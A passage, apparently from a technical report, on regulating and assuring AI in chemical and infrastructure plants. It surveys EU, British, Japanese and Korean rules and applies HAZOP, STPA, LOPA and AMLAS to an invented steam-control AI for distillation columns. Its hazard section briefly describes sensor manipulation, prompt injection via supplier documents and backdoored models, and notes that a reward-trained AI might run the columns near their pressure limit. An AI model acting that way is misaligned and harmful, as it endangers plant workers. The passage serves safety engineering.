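An infrastructure AI is high-risk if its supplier intends it as a safety component for running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or a public supply of electricity, gas, heat or water. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines also require the organisation using the AI to be a "critical entity", meaning that a government has designated it under a separate directive on essential services. Under the draft, a safety AI at a waterworks would be high-risk only if the waterworks had been designated.

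Refineries, chemical works and steelworks are not on the list. AI at these plants can still be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) covers this second route. The products include pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. An AI that a chemical works develops to run its own reactor would often fit neither route. The EU's Seveso III Directive would still require the site's operator to review its safety arrangements when a modification could significantly affect the danger of a major accident.

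Both routes depend on the definition of "safety component", which the European Union changed in July. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The definition can be hard to apply to an AI that adjusts a furnace's fuel to save energy. If the worst its errors can do is waste fuel, it falls outside the definition. If an error could overheat a tube until it burst, the AI appears to fall within the definition, however the supplier describes it. But a trip might cut off the fuel before the tube burst, and the definition does not specify whether to count such safeguards when deciding if a failure "would endanger" anyone. If they count, whether the product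 is a safety component could depend on how good the trip is at each plant, which the supplier may not know when classifying the product before sale, as it must.

The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* suggest that safeguards affect whether an AI system is high-risk. A tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. A robot that patrols a heating plant and only detects problems is not high-risk either. An AI used as a pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk, and so is one that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

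Some of the Commission's draft examples are difficult to reconcile. The Commission counts an AI that detects anomalies in electricity grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown, but not when it detects them for an operator to check, because it then only enriches the operator's decision. Many products would match both descriptions. The Commission also excludes a system that warns of coming outages, noting that a false warning does not cause an outage. It does not mention the more dangerous error, a missed warning, which matters if operators have come to rely on the system. The Commission published these drafts for comment in May, before the new definition became law, so the final version may draw the line elsewhere.

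Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider (usually the supplier) must show that it has managed the risks over the system's life and used suitable training data. It must also supply technical documentation and instructions, and design the system to keep logs, allow human oversight and be accurate, robust and secure. For infrastructure AI, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside body, and signs a declaration. The organisation that uses the system has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping the logs.

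The AI Act's checks therefore apply mainly before a supplier puts a system on the market. Nobody has to decide whether the system suits a particular site, unless the company running the site is also the provider. A company becomes the provider if it builds a high-risk system for its own use, or if it turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for example by using an optimiser to prevent overpressure. In the second case, the 2026 amendment requires the original supplier to tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one, and cautious suppliers will probably do so.

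The duties for infrastructure AI now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers the type and model as well as the individual unit, so a supplier that sells one pressure controller in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones for years without meeting the new requirements.

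Plants that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whatever the system's risk class. They do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a given level.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

A stricter European rule for some AI starts earlier, on 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the existing law on machinery. From then on, an independent body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and any machinery with such a system built in, before the manufacturer sells it. The manufacturer can't avoid this assessment by following a published standard, although it can for most machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives the same start date and describes the regulation's overlap with the AI Act.

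The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning in service, but it might not cover one that engineers train once and then freeze. A frozen model's behaviour no longer evolves, although it came from the same kind of learning. Most industrial models are easier to approve when frozen, so the rule's reach depends heavily on whether the term covers frozen models.

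The rule also covers only part of a process plant. Machinery generally means equipment with a drive and moving parts, such as a compressor, a conveyor or a robot. The rule therefore covers an AI that stops a robot arm when a person comes near, but usually not one that shuts off the heat to a distillation column.

The 2026 amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's main product route, so that manufacturers would not have to follow two overlapping laws. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the independent body will assess learning components mainly against general machinery requirements, plus a few written for self-evolving systems.

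### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Britain has no AI law of this kind for industry. HSE relies on the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which applies to any technology because it sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. HSE expects employers to assess the risks of AI, including cyber security risks, and they must reduce those risks so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE aims for AI risk eventually to be "no longer novel" and managed like any other.

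This approach covers all sectors and types of model, but it gives a company little help in deciding how much evidence is enough. If the company is prosecuted after an accident, it must prove under the Act that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so a written record of the deployment decision could be its main defence. HSE has already supported research on AI in process safety at major-hazard sites. It now plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety regulation applies to AI, which its position at the end of 2025 did not promise.

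Japan published advice specifically for plants much earlier. In 2020 its industry, labour and fire authorities issued voluntary guidelines on assessing the reliability of AI in plant safety, and revised them in 2021. An engineer who follows them starts from what the plant needs the AI to achieve, turns this into requirements for the AI's output, and then checks whether the model and its data have the qualities that should make such output likely. For an AI that estimates the remaining thickness of a pipe wall, the requirement might be a limit on how often it overestimates, since that error could leave a weak pipe in service. The guidelines include worked examples of this kind.

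South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Businesses must manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in listed fields, provide for human supervision, and keep documents that show what they did. The listed fields include energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities, but not chemical manufacturing. The duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so a power company that only uses a supplier's AI internally may have none of them. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

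### Advice on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance on AI in operational technology with other American agencies and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It comes closer than any of the laws above to describing a go/no-go check before deployment of industrial AI, but every action in it is voluntary.

The agencies first ask owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job as well. If the owner still wants AI, they should test it first on equipment built for tests, then on realistic systems outside production with real hardware connected. The AI should enter the live plant only after sufficient testing outside production, and should then undergo additional testing. The owner should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and should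 limit how far AI controls equipment without a person in the loop. The agencies also say that humans remain responsible for functional safety.

The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions, both because the models can invent facts and because the agencies doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. The warning plainly covers a language model that orders a shutdown. The guidance does not settle whether it also covers a model that summarises the alarms for an operator who then decides on the shutdown. The operator formally makes that decision, but may have seen only what the model put in the summary. A site that wants to follow the warning has to decide for itself whether it applies to such tools.

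The guidance also contains a fictional assessment of an AI meant to detect generator failures 30 days ahead. The assessment lists only one risk, that the owner might replace equipment too early. It omits the risk of a missed failure, which is more serious for safety, and an owner who used the example as a template would omit it too.

The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than operational technology (OT). The main document on AI and functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. It classifies AI by its role, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no possible effect on one. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that are sufficient.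 No adequate set of methods is known for Class III.

This lets a gate team ask a supplier which class the product belongs to and what evidence supports that. The supplier cannot answer with a certificate of compliance, because a technical report contains no requirements that a product could pass or fail. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements in one part and give guidance and examples in two others, but all three parts were still drafts in 2025. Even after publication, the technical specification would bind a plant only if a contract or regulator required it or the company chose to adopt it.

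In 2026, NIST began work on a profile that adapts its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations of every kind, to critical infrastructure. The profile could help operators and suppliers agree on what evidence to exchange, but it won't require a go/no-go check before start-up.

### Binding duties and what they can miss

| Requirement | Force in December 2026 | Who must act | AI it can miss |
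|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-startup safety review | Binding | Employer | AI that leaves the process safety information unchanged |
| US management of change | Binding | Employer | Retrained models treated as replacements in kind |
| IEC 61511 assessment | Standard that regulators use as a benchmark | Plant operator | AI outside the trips |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly the supplier | Most AI in refineries and chemical works; models already on sale |
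| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027 | Manufacturer | AI on equipment without moving parts; perhaps frozen models |
| British health and safety law | Binding | Employer | None by type, but no set standard of evidence |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding, with fines on hold | AI businesses | AI in chemical works; AI that a plant only uses |
| CISA guidance, Japanese guidelines, ISO/IEC TR 5469, NIST framework | Voluntary | Nobody | Any AI whose owner ignores them |

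AI that affects safety through people's decisions is especially easy to miss. For example, a European chemical works might use an AI tool to decide when to inspect its relief valves. The works is not in a listed infrastructure sector, and the tool is not part of a machine or an automatic shutdown system. The Seveso III Directive requires a review only if the modification could significantly affect the danger of a major accident, and the operator makes that judgement first. A manager who regards the tool as scheduling software may never consider whether it needs a review.

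At an American plant, the Code of Federal Regulations would further restrict the same tool. It requires employers to inspect relief devices at least as often as manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice call for, and more often if experience shows the need. The AI therefore can't lawfully extend the intervals beyond that limit. But the employer can comply without ever testing whether the AI identifies the valves that are about to fail.

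## Defining what is being approved and finding its hazards

Before a gate team can judge an AI, the AI's sponsors have to write down exactly what they want to install. The team then works out how the AI could put the plant in a dangerous state, and how often that would be tolerable. The example from here on is an invented chemical plant.

### Three distillation columns

The works has three identical distillation columns, tall vessels that separate a flammable liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom of each column, and a condenser at the top cools the rising vapour back into liquid. If the steam boils off more vapour than the condenser can condense, the pressure rises. In the worst case the column ruptures, and the escaping vapour catches fire and kills someone.

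At present a conventional controller holds the steam flow at a value the operators choose. Too little steam spoils the product, so operators usually choose more than they need. The company wants an AI to set the steam flow on all three columns instead, to save energy.

Each column has three safeguards against too much steam. An alarm warns the operators, who can cut the steam by hand. A high-pressure trip shuts off the steam automatically. If the pressure still rises, a relief valve opens and lets vapour out before the column can burst.

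### What the application must fix

| Item | Entry for the column AI |
|---|---|
| Task | Set the steam flow to each column so that the product stays pure with as little steam as possible |
| Authority | Closed-loop control of the three steam flows; no access to alarms, trips or other valves |
| Operating envelope | Steady running on the usual feed, with condensers and sensors in service; no start-ups or shutdowns |
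| Connections | Reads temperatures, pressures and flows from the control system and writes three steam settings back; no internet connection |
| Version | One frozen model, identified together with its software and training data |
| Reason for using AI | Saves steam that a well-tuned conventional controller would not |

A vague entry can hide a hazard. If the task were "optimise the columns", nobody could tell whether the AI might also reduce the cooling.

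The envelope describes when the AI should run, but the AI may also receive inputs from outside it. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, separates the inputs an AI should meet in operation from those it would receive if another part of the system failed or somebody attacked it. If a temperature sensor on column 2 breaks and reads zero, the column is outside the envelope, but the AI will still calculate a steam flow from the zero unless something switches it off. The application therefore has to explain where the envelope ends and what happens when the plant leaves it.

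Each connection is a way for errors or attackers to get in. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners to prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no lasting connection back in. This works well for an AI that only forecasts maintenance. A closed-loop controller must send commands to the plant, so the company can follow the advice only in part, for example by running the AI on a computer inside the control network.

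The version entry has to cover the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process and the finished model. Adelard want the company to control these together because even a change in the order of the training data can significantly alter the model. The column AI is also frozen. If it kept learning, the team would have to show that every change it might make to itself was safe, which Adelard consider infeasible in most cases.

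Finally, the sponsors have to explain why a conventional solution would not be good enough. The fair comparison is with a well-tuned conventional controller, which may already save much of the steam. Showing that the AI does no harm is not enough because, as Adelard observe, if every output within certain bounds is safe, a random number generator kept within those bounds would be safe too. An AI that adds significant new hazards for a small benefit in some conditions is unlikely to pass the ALARP test.

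### HAZOP: searching for deviations

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured meeting in which people who know a plant look for ways its process conditions could deviate from what the designers intended, on the premise that hazards arise from such deviations. Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain devised the method in the 1960s, according to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026).

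The team works through the plant in five steps:

1. It divides the plant into small parts, such as the steam line to one column.
2. It writes down what each part should do.
3. It combines a guideword, such as "more" or "late", with each flow or signal to describe a deviation.
4. It lists the causes and consequences of each credible deviation, and the safeguards already in place.
5. It assigns somebody to act wherever the safeguards look too weak.

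The guidewords can be applied to information as well as to liquids. The hydropower study applied them to the control of a spillway gate, where sensor readings, alarms and commands pass between the reservoir, the operators and the gate's motor. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) used SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer systems, in which analysts apply guidewords to the information that passes between components. For an AI, the team can therefore treat each input and command as a flow. IET suggests the guidewords "none", "too much", "too little", "too early", "too late", "as well as", "part of", "opposite" and "other than".

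A few rows for the column AI might look like this:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | AI sets more steam than the condenser can handle | Temperature sensor reads low; feed unlike the training data | Overpressure, rupture and fire | Alarm, trip, relief valve |
| Less | AI sets too little steam | Temperature sensor reads high | Light, flammable liquid stays in the bottom product and gives off vapour in a storage tank | Product test before transfer |
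| Late | AI cuts the steam several minutes after cooling fails | Slow data link; few cooling failures in the training data | Overpressure, rupture and fire | Alarm, trip, relief valve |
| None | AI sends no new setting | Computer or network stops | Steam stays at its last value while the feed changes | Automatic return to the conventional controller |
| Other than | AI sends column 1's setting to column 2 | Wrong label after a software update | Too much steam in one column, too little in the other | Alarm, trip, relief valve; product test |

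The "less" row shows why the team should try guidewords that seem harmless. Too little steam, which sounds like a quality problem, can move the hazard to a storage tank that the column's trip and relief valve don't protect.

The quality of the table depends on who helps write it. An experienced operator knows what happens when cooling fails on a hot afternoon, but may not know that a model can do badly on feeds that were rare in its training data. IET recommends including a data scientist, who could suggest kinds of failure the others have never seen.

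### STPA: searching for unsafe commands

An accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Suppose a technician reduces the cooling water to column 2 for maintenance and tells the operators, but the AI has no measurement of the cooling water. The AI keeps setting the steam flow that would normally be right, and the pressure rises. A team that looks only for broken parts could easily miss this hazard.

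System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases. It treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of broken components. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes it as an attempt to fill gaps left by HAZOP and other older methods. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical instructions for the method, which has four steps.

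The first step is to define the losses and hazards. For the columns, the loss is a death and the hazard is a pressure higher than the column can withstand. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the pressure must stay below that level. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints in this way for advanced AI systems. One is that safeguards must always match the abilities and autonomy of the model in use. A plant that swapped its AI for a more capable one would have to check that its safeguards were still adequate.

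**Step 2 is to draw the control structure**, a diagram of who or what sends commands and what information comes back. The operators switch the AI on and off, the AI sets the steam, and sensors report temperatures and pressures to both. The trip appears separately because it can shut off the steam whatever the AI commands.

**Step 3: identify unsafe control actions.** Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, distinguishes four types: a necessary command is missing, a command is unsafe, a command comes too early or too late, or an action stops too soon or goes on too long. For the column AI, these could be:

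- The AI does not cut the steam when the condenser loses cooling.
- The AI raises the steam when the condenser is already at its limit.
- The AI cuts the steam only after the pressure has risen too far.
- The AI keeps a high steam flow going too long after the feed has changed.

**Step 4 is to find out why each unsafe control action could happen.** A controller acts on its process model, which represents the state of the plant, and accidents often occur when that model is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded before landing. The vibration set off the touchdown signal, so the computer disabled the thrusters while the craft was still in the air, and it crashed.

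The column with reduced cooling fits the same pattern because the AI receives the same inputs as it would with full cooling. The company could add a cooling-water measurement to those inputs, or require operators to switch the AI off before anyone works on the cooling. Either remedy changes the application, so the team would have to revise it and repeat the affected parts of the analysis.

STPA also works for AI that only informs people, because the operator is also a controller with a mental model of the plant. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) discusses STPA for a system that tells operators where leaked hydrogen may spread. An operator who relies on a wrong prediction could send someone into a room full of gas.

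A recent experiment in cyber defence shows why the plant's state matters in step 3. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an AI agent that researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden trained on a replica of an industrial network. Every 30 seconds the agent used six counts of network traffic to estimate how far an intruder had got. It could then do nothing, restart one of several computers, or restart one of two water-tank processes. The best version performed almost as well as one that had full knowledge of the network's state.

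None of the six numbers the agent receives is a water level, so it cannot tell a nearly full tank from a half-empty one. Restarting the controls may be harmless when the tank is half-empty but cause a spill when it is nearly full. A high score for stopping intruders would not reveal this hazard. The researchers left operational safety for future work.

### Applying STPA to a learned controller

Step 4 is harder for a neural network because engineers cannot read its rules to learn why it might give an unsafe command. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced part of the diagram work with experiments. It studied a model of a delivery drone whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and receives rewards for good results.

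They first set limits, such as a minimum distance of 0.25 metres from obstacles, and trained the controller on the whole flight for 20 million time steps. They then divided the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, to test each phase separately. For each phase they looked for actions that were too large or too small, badly timed, missing, or of the right kind but wrong for the situation. Their method tests when these occur by systematically disturbing the controller, for example with sensor noise, delayed responses, a half-blocked view or winds of up to 40 miles an hour.

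Engineers can use the results to limit the drone to conditions in which it flew safely, or to retrain it for the conditions in which it did not. A team could do the same for the columns, with steady running, feed changes and loss of cooling as the phases, and sensor errors and slow valves as the disturbances. The team would need a good simulation, because nobody should cut the cooling on a live column to test the AI.

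Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot give formal guarantees for an arbitrary neural network and that people still have to interpret the results. The search also covers only the disturbances somebody thought to include. For example, if nobody includes a dirty condenser, simulating sensor noise will not show how the AI handles one.

Another obstacle is that methods such as STPA take a lot of time and depend on experienced safety engineers. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) report that developers of machine-learning products rarely use such methods, and propose letting language models do part of the work, with people checking the critical steps. Language models could be useful for suggesting extra causes, but using them to replace the meeting would be risky because reviewers can easily miss an omission.

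The effort can be modest, however. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight and concerns an online service rather than a chemical plant, but five months of part-time work is a small effort compared with the harm from the accidents described earlier.

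### Causes that come with the AI

Some causes of hazards, such as a broken sensor, can affect any controller. Others arise because the AI learned from data, or because people treat it as more capable than it is. Adelard calls unwanted behaviours of this kind pathologies and distinguishes them from their symptoms, the signs that somebody could notice. Some pathologies have no symptoms, so people doing a hazard study cannot assume that an operator will spot them.

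*Drift* is a change that gradually makes the plant less like the training data. For example, dirt builds up in a condenser over several months, so the condenser removes less heat. A steam setting that the AI learned was safe with a clean condenser now produces a higher pressure. The change from one day to the next is too small to notice. IET also mentions seasonal changes and sensors that lose their calibration.

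*Plausible false output* is an error that looks like a normal answer. Operators would notice at once if the AI set the steam to zero, but a steam flow slightly too high for today's feed looks like any other setting. If the company later added a language model to read the shift notes and pass the next feed to the column AI, its output could name the wrong feed in a clear sentence. Adelard see no general way to stop language models from generating made-up facts, so something outside the model has to catch these errors.

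*Misplaced trust* can cause an accident even if the AI has not changed. Operators who have seen it run the columns well for months might leave it on during a start-up, although the application excludes start-ups. Adelard warn that people who overestimate an AI may extend it to uses nobody has checked it for.

*Manipulation* of the data, the model or its instructions can let attackers cause wrong results or get round safety measures, CISA warns. Someone who made a temperature read slightly low could get the AI to add steam without having access to the AI itself. Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a supplier's document. Adelard adds that a model trained by somebody else may contain a backdoor that makes it misbehave only in particular circumstances. Backdoors can be accidental as well as deliberate.

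An AI can also do what its training rewarded and still be dangerous. If the reward counted only purity and steam, the AI might learn to run the columns close to their pressure limit. The trip would then have to act more often, as in the petrol tank example.

All three columns run the same model, so any of these causes could affect them at the same time. A study based on one column, with the others treated as identical, would describe the equipment correctly but could miss a simultaneous failure.

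### Why a complete hazard list is hard to claim

When a sponsor claims that the team has found every hazard in conventional equipment, engineers support the claim by showing how each component responds to its inputs and how it can fail. Adelard argue that this knowledge is usually missing for an AI, and that its absence undermines any claim to have found every hazard.

The AI's task is hard to specify because nobody can write down the right steam flow for every combination of feed, weather, dirt and product. If somebody could, conventional software could follow those rules and the plant would not need AI. Without a definition of the right flow, it is also hard to define a wrong one. If the AI cuts the steam to column 3 for ten minutes and then raises it sharply, it may have found a cheaper way to run the column or it may be failing, and the first few minutes could look the same in both cases.

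A team can avoid part of this problem by starting from the plant instead of the AI. The column AI sets only three steam flows, and each can go wrong only by being too high, too low, badly timed, unstable or sent to the wrong column. The team can work out what each error would do to a column without knowing its cause. But it still cannot list all the conditions in which the AI would make each error, so it cannot use the hazard study to estimate how often the errors will occur.

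Some methods make gaps easier to find. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a formal way to build the scenarios of step 4 so that reviewers can check them for completeness. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) credits STPA with finding risky scenarios that are not obvious. However, finding some of these scenarios does not show how many remain, since nobody has a full list to compare with.

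*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains exercises that test how well people find problems. In one, participants have 90 minutes to find new objections without automated help, using guidewords adapted from HAZOP, including "partial", "deferred" and "assumed". In another, somebody plants two or three serious errors in a plausible analysis, and the decision-maker has to find them without knowing how many there are. If a gate team missed two of three planted errors in the column study, its manager would have good reason to doubt that the team had found most of the real ones. Finding all three would be weaker evidence of a thorough review, because real omissions may be harder to see than errors somebody thought to plant.

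### Turning the hazard into a risk budget

Once the team has a scenario, it has to work out how often the scenario could lead to an accident. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simple way to do this. It has been in general use since a textbook appeared in 2001, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), a paper by two of its originators. LOPA extends the petrol tank calculation to several protection layers:

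accident frequency = excursion frequency × PFD of the first layer × PFD of the second layer × …

An *excursion* here is an occasion when the AI sets the steam flow so high that the column would reach a dangerous pressure if no safeguard acted. The frequencies are per column-year, which is one column running for one year.

| Safeguard | PFD | In words |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure trip | 0.005 | fails 1 time in 200 |
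| Relief valve | 0.01 | fails 1 time in 100 |
| Operator response to the alarm | 0.1, only if proven | fails 1 time in 10 |

The company has decided to tolerate a fatal fire from this cause at most once in 100,000 column-years, a frequency of 0.00001. Without any credit for the operators, the trip and the relief valve would both fail in

0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005

of all excursions, or 1 in 20,000. The AI may therefore cause at most

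0.00001 ÷ 0.00005 = 0.2 excursions per column-year.

That is one excursion every five years on each column, or about one every 20 months somewhere in the plant. If the company can prove that operators would respond in time nine times out of ten, all three safeguards would fail in only 0.000005 of excursions, and the budget rises to

0.00001 ÷ 0.000005 = 2 excursions per column-year.

The trip would not have to act more often under the larger budget, because the operators would deal with nine in ten excursions first. But if the company used the larger budget and the operators did not respond, accidents would happen at ten times the tolerable frequency.

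The smaller budget is about twice the lowest failure rate that IEC 61511 lets engineers assume for an ordinary control system, so it is not unusually strict. It may still be hard to show that the AI meets this budget, given Adelard's doubts about proving the reliability of an AI component.

The budget's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the PFDs. AIChE's *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* (2013), from the American professional body for chemical engineers, describes basic LOPA as an estimate to the nearest order of magnitude. For relief valves, the textbook uses a PFD of 0.01 for screening, assuming the company has designed the valve adequately and inspects and maintains it. Values elsewhere range from 0.1 to 0.00001, according to an AIChE correction sheet. If the columns' relief valves had a PFD of 0.1, the budget without operator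 credit would fall from 0.2 to 0.02 excursions per column-year.

The example also simplifies in two ways. First, it counts only one cause of dangerous pressure in the column, which is the AI supplying too much steam. A cooling failure or a blocked vapour line can also cause it, and if the company's limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to all causes together, only part of that limit would be left for the AI. Second, the example leaves out the storage-tank hazard from too little steam, which would need its own calculation.

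The example also assumes that every excursion kills someone if all the safeguards fail. In a real plant, the column might withstand the pressure, the vapour might not ignite, or nobody might be nearby. Engineers call such factors conditional modifiers. If they could show that only one unprotected excursion in ten would be fatal, the budget would be ten times larger. Ignoring other causes of overpressure makes the AI's budget too large, while assuming the worst outcome makes it too small, and these errors may not cancel out.

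## Testing the AI and judging how much the tests prove

The gate team has to find out whether the column AI stays within its limit of 0.2 dangerous excursions per column-year. It starts with recorded data, where an error does no harm, and works towards tests on the live plant. Each kind of test can reveal errors that the others miss. The team also has to judge how low an error rate the results support.

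### Turning a safety requirement into tests

A team can't directly test a model against a plant requirement such as "The AI must not cause overpressure", because the model only produces steam settings. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a University of York method for turning such requirements into ones a team can test.

AMLAS has six stages. The team defines the AI's role in the plant, writes safety requirements for the model, specifies and collects the data, trains the model, verifies it independently, and tests it as part of the whole system. If the model fails at one stage, the team returns to an earlier one.

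The requirements must cover both performance and robustness, where robustness means performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. They must also address the outputs that affect safety. For example, a car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than one that misreads it as 30, but an ordinary accuracy score counts the two errors equally.

For the column AI, the translation might look like this:

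| Item | Entry for the column AI |
|---|---|
| Plant requirement | The steam never boils off more vapour than the condenser can handle |
| Performance | When cooling falls, the AI cuts the steam before the pressure becomes dangerous |
| Robustness | It still does so when one temperature sensor reads low |
| Data: relevance | The records come from these columns with their present sensors |
| Data: completeness | They include every usual feed, hot and cold days, clean and dirty condensers, and lost cooling |
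| Data: accuracy | Engineers have checked the sensor readings and the condenser limits |
| Data: balance | There are enough cooling failures to judge what the AI does in them |
| Test | A separate team cuts the cooling in a simulation, with and without a faulty sensor, and measures the highest pressure |

AMLAS requires three sets of data. Developers train the model on one and use another to compare candidate models. A separate team keeps the third, the verification data, hidden from the developers and uses it to look for realistic ways to make the model fail. If the developers knew these cases, they could correct the model's answers to them without removing the underlying weakness. A plant that buys its AI can do something similar by withholding the records of a few past upsets from the supplier and testing the AI on them.

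In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) present a newer account of the method and report its use in healthcare, cars and aerospace. They designed the method mainly for models that learn once from labelled examples, not for language models.

### Checking what the data cover

Adelard want the data to cover accident conditions and failures of other components, such as sensors. A plant's records contain very little data from these conditions, although the plant often relies on the AI most when they occur.

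The team should also test start-ups, in case an operator leaves the AI on during one. The team needs to know what steam flow the AI would set and whether anything would switch it off.

A team can check coverage by dividing each condition from the hazard study into a few bands and counting the records in every combination. With three feeds, three outdoor temperature ranges, clean or dirty condensers, three cooling states and four sensor states, the columns have 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 216 combinations. The AMLAS guidance gives a road-sign example with 16,856 combinations. Few teams can get records for every combination, so most have to explain why the gaps do not make the system unsafe.

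The team should count separate events as well as rows of data. A two-day upset recorded every minute produces 2,880 rows but is only one event. If the developers split those rows between the training and test data, the AI will have seen near-copies of the test cases. Keeping each upset entirely in one set avoids this.

Gaps in test data are hard to fill. Adelard considers real data from the intended site the most convincing, but there is rarely enough of it. Data from other plants may cover a different mix of conditions, and even a detailed simulation simplifies the plant.

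Adding extra examples of dangerous conditions helps the team find errors, but the error rate on the enriched data is no longer the rate to expect at the plant. To estimate that, the team has to weight each condition by how often it occurs. If the AI wrongly keeps the steam high in 10% of cooling failures, and cooling fails once in five column-years, this cause adds

0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 excursions per column-year.

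### Why average accuracy hides dangerous errors

An AI can score 99.9% on a test and still fail every time the column is in danger. If the test covers 10,000 hours of operation and the condenser has lost cooling in ten of them, an AI that is wrong in all ten and right in every normal hour gets that score.

A simulated delivery vehicle shows the same problem to a lesser degree. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error. The vehicle had to reach a target before its energy ran out, spend little time in zones that could damage its load, and avoid an obstacle. The developers tested it in 1,000 random layouts, and the verification plan added 500 random layouts and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

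| Measure | Requirement | Developers' random trials | Verification, random trials | Verification, starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the random trials but missed two when it started near the obstacle. A mathematical model built from 5,000 further trials also predicted that the vehicle would pass, so using a different method of analysis did not expose the problem.

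In 250 trials, chance alone can easily move a success rate by six percentage points, so 57.6% is not clear evidence that the true rate is below 60%. Nor does 60.2% in 1,000 trials establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the reported 15.9 steps is an average, so many missions could have exceeded the limit. It would have been more informative to report the share that did.

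AI that only gives warnings needs another comparison. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to compare an AI's false positives with the base rate of true positives. Suppose one relief valve in 1,000 is faulty, and a tool flags 99% of faulty valves but also 1% of sound ones. In 1,000 valves, it will flag about ten sound ones and one faulty one. Only about 9% of its warnings will be correct, and technicians may start to ignore them.

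### From recorded data to the live plant

**Held-out data** are records that the developers set aside before training. Testing the model on them shows whether it has learned a pattern that carries over to new cases or has fitted the training examples too closely. Adelard describe a medical model that learns to recognise the hospital's name on an X-ray instead of the disease, because most of the positive cases came from that hospital.

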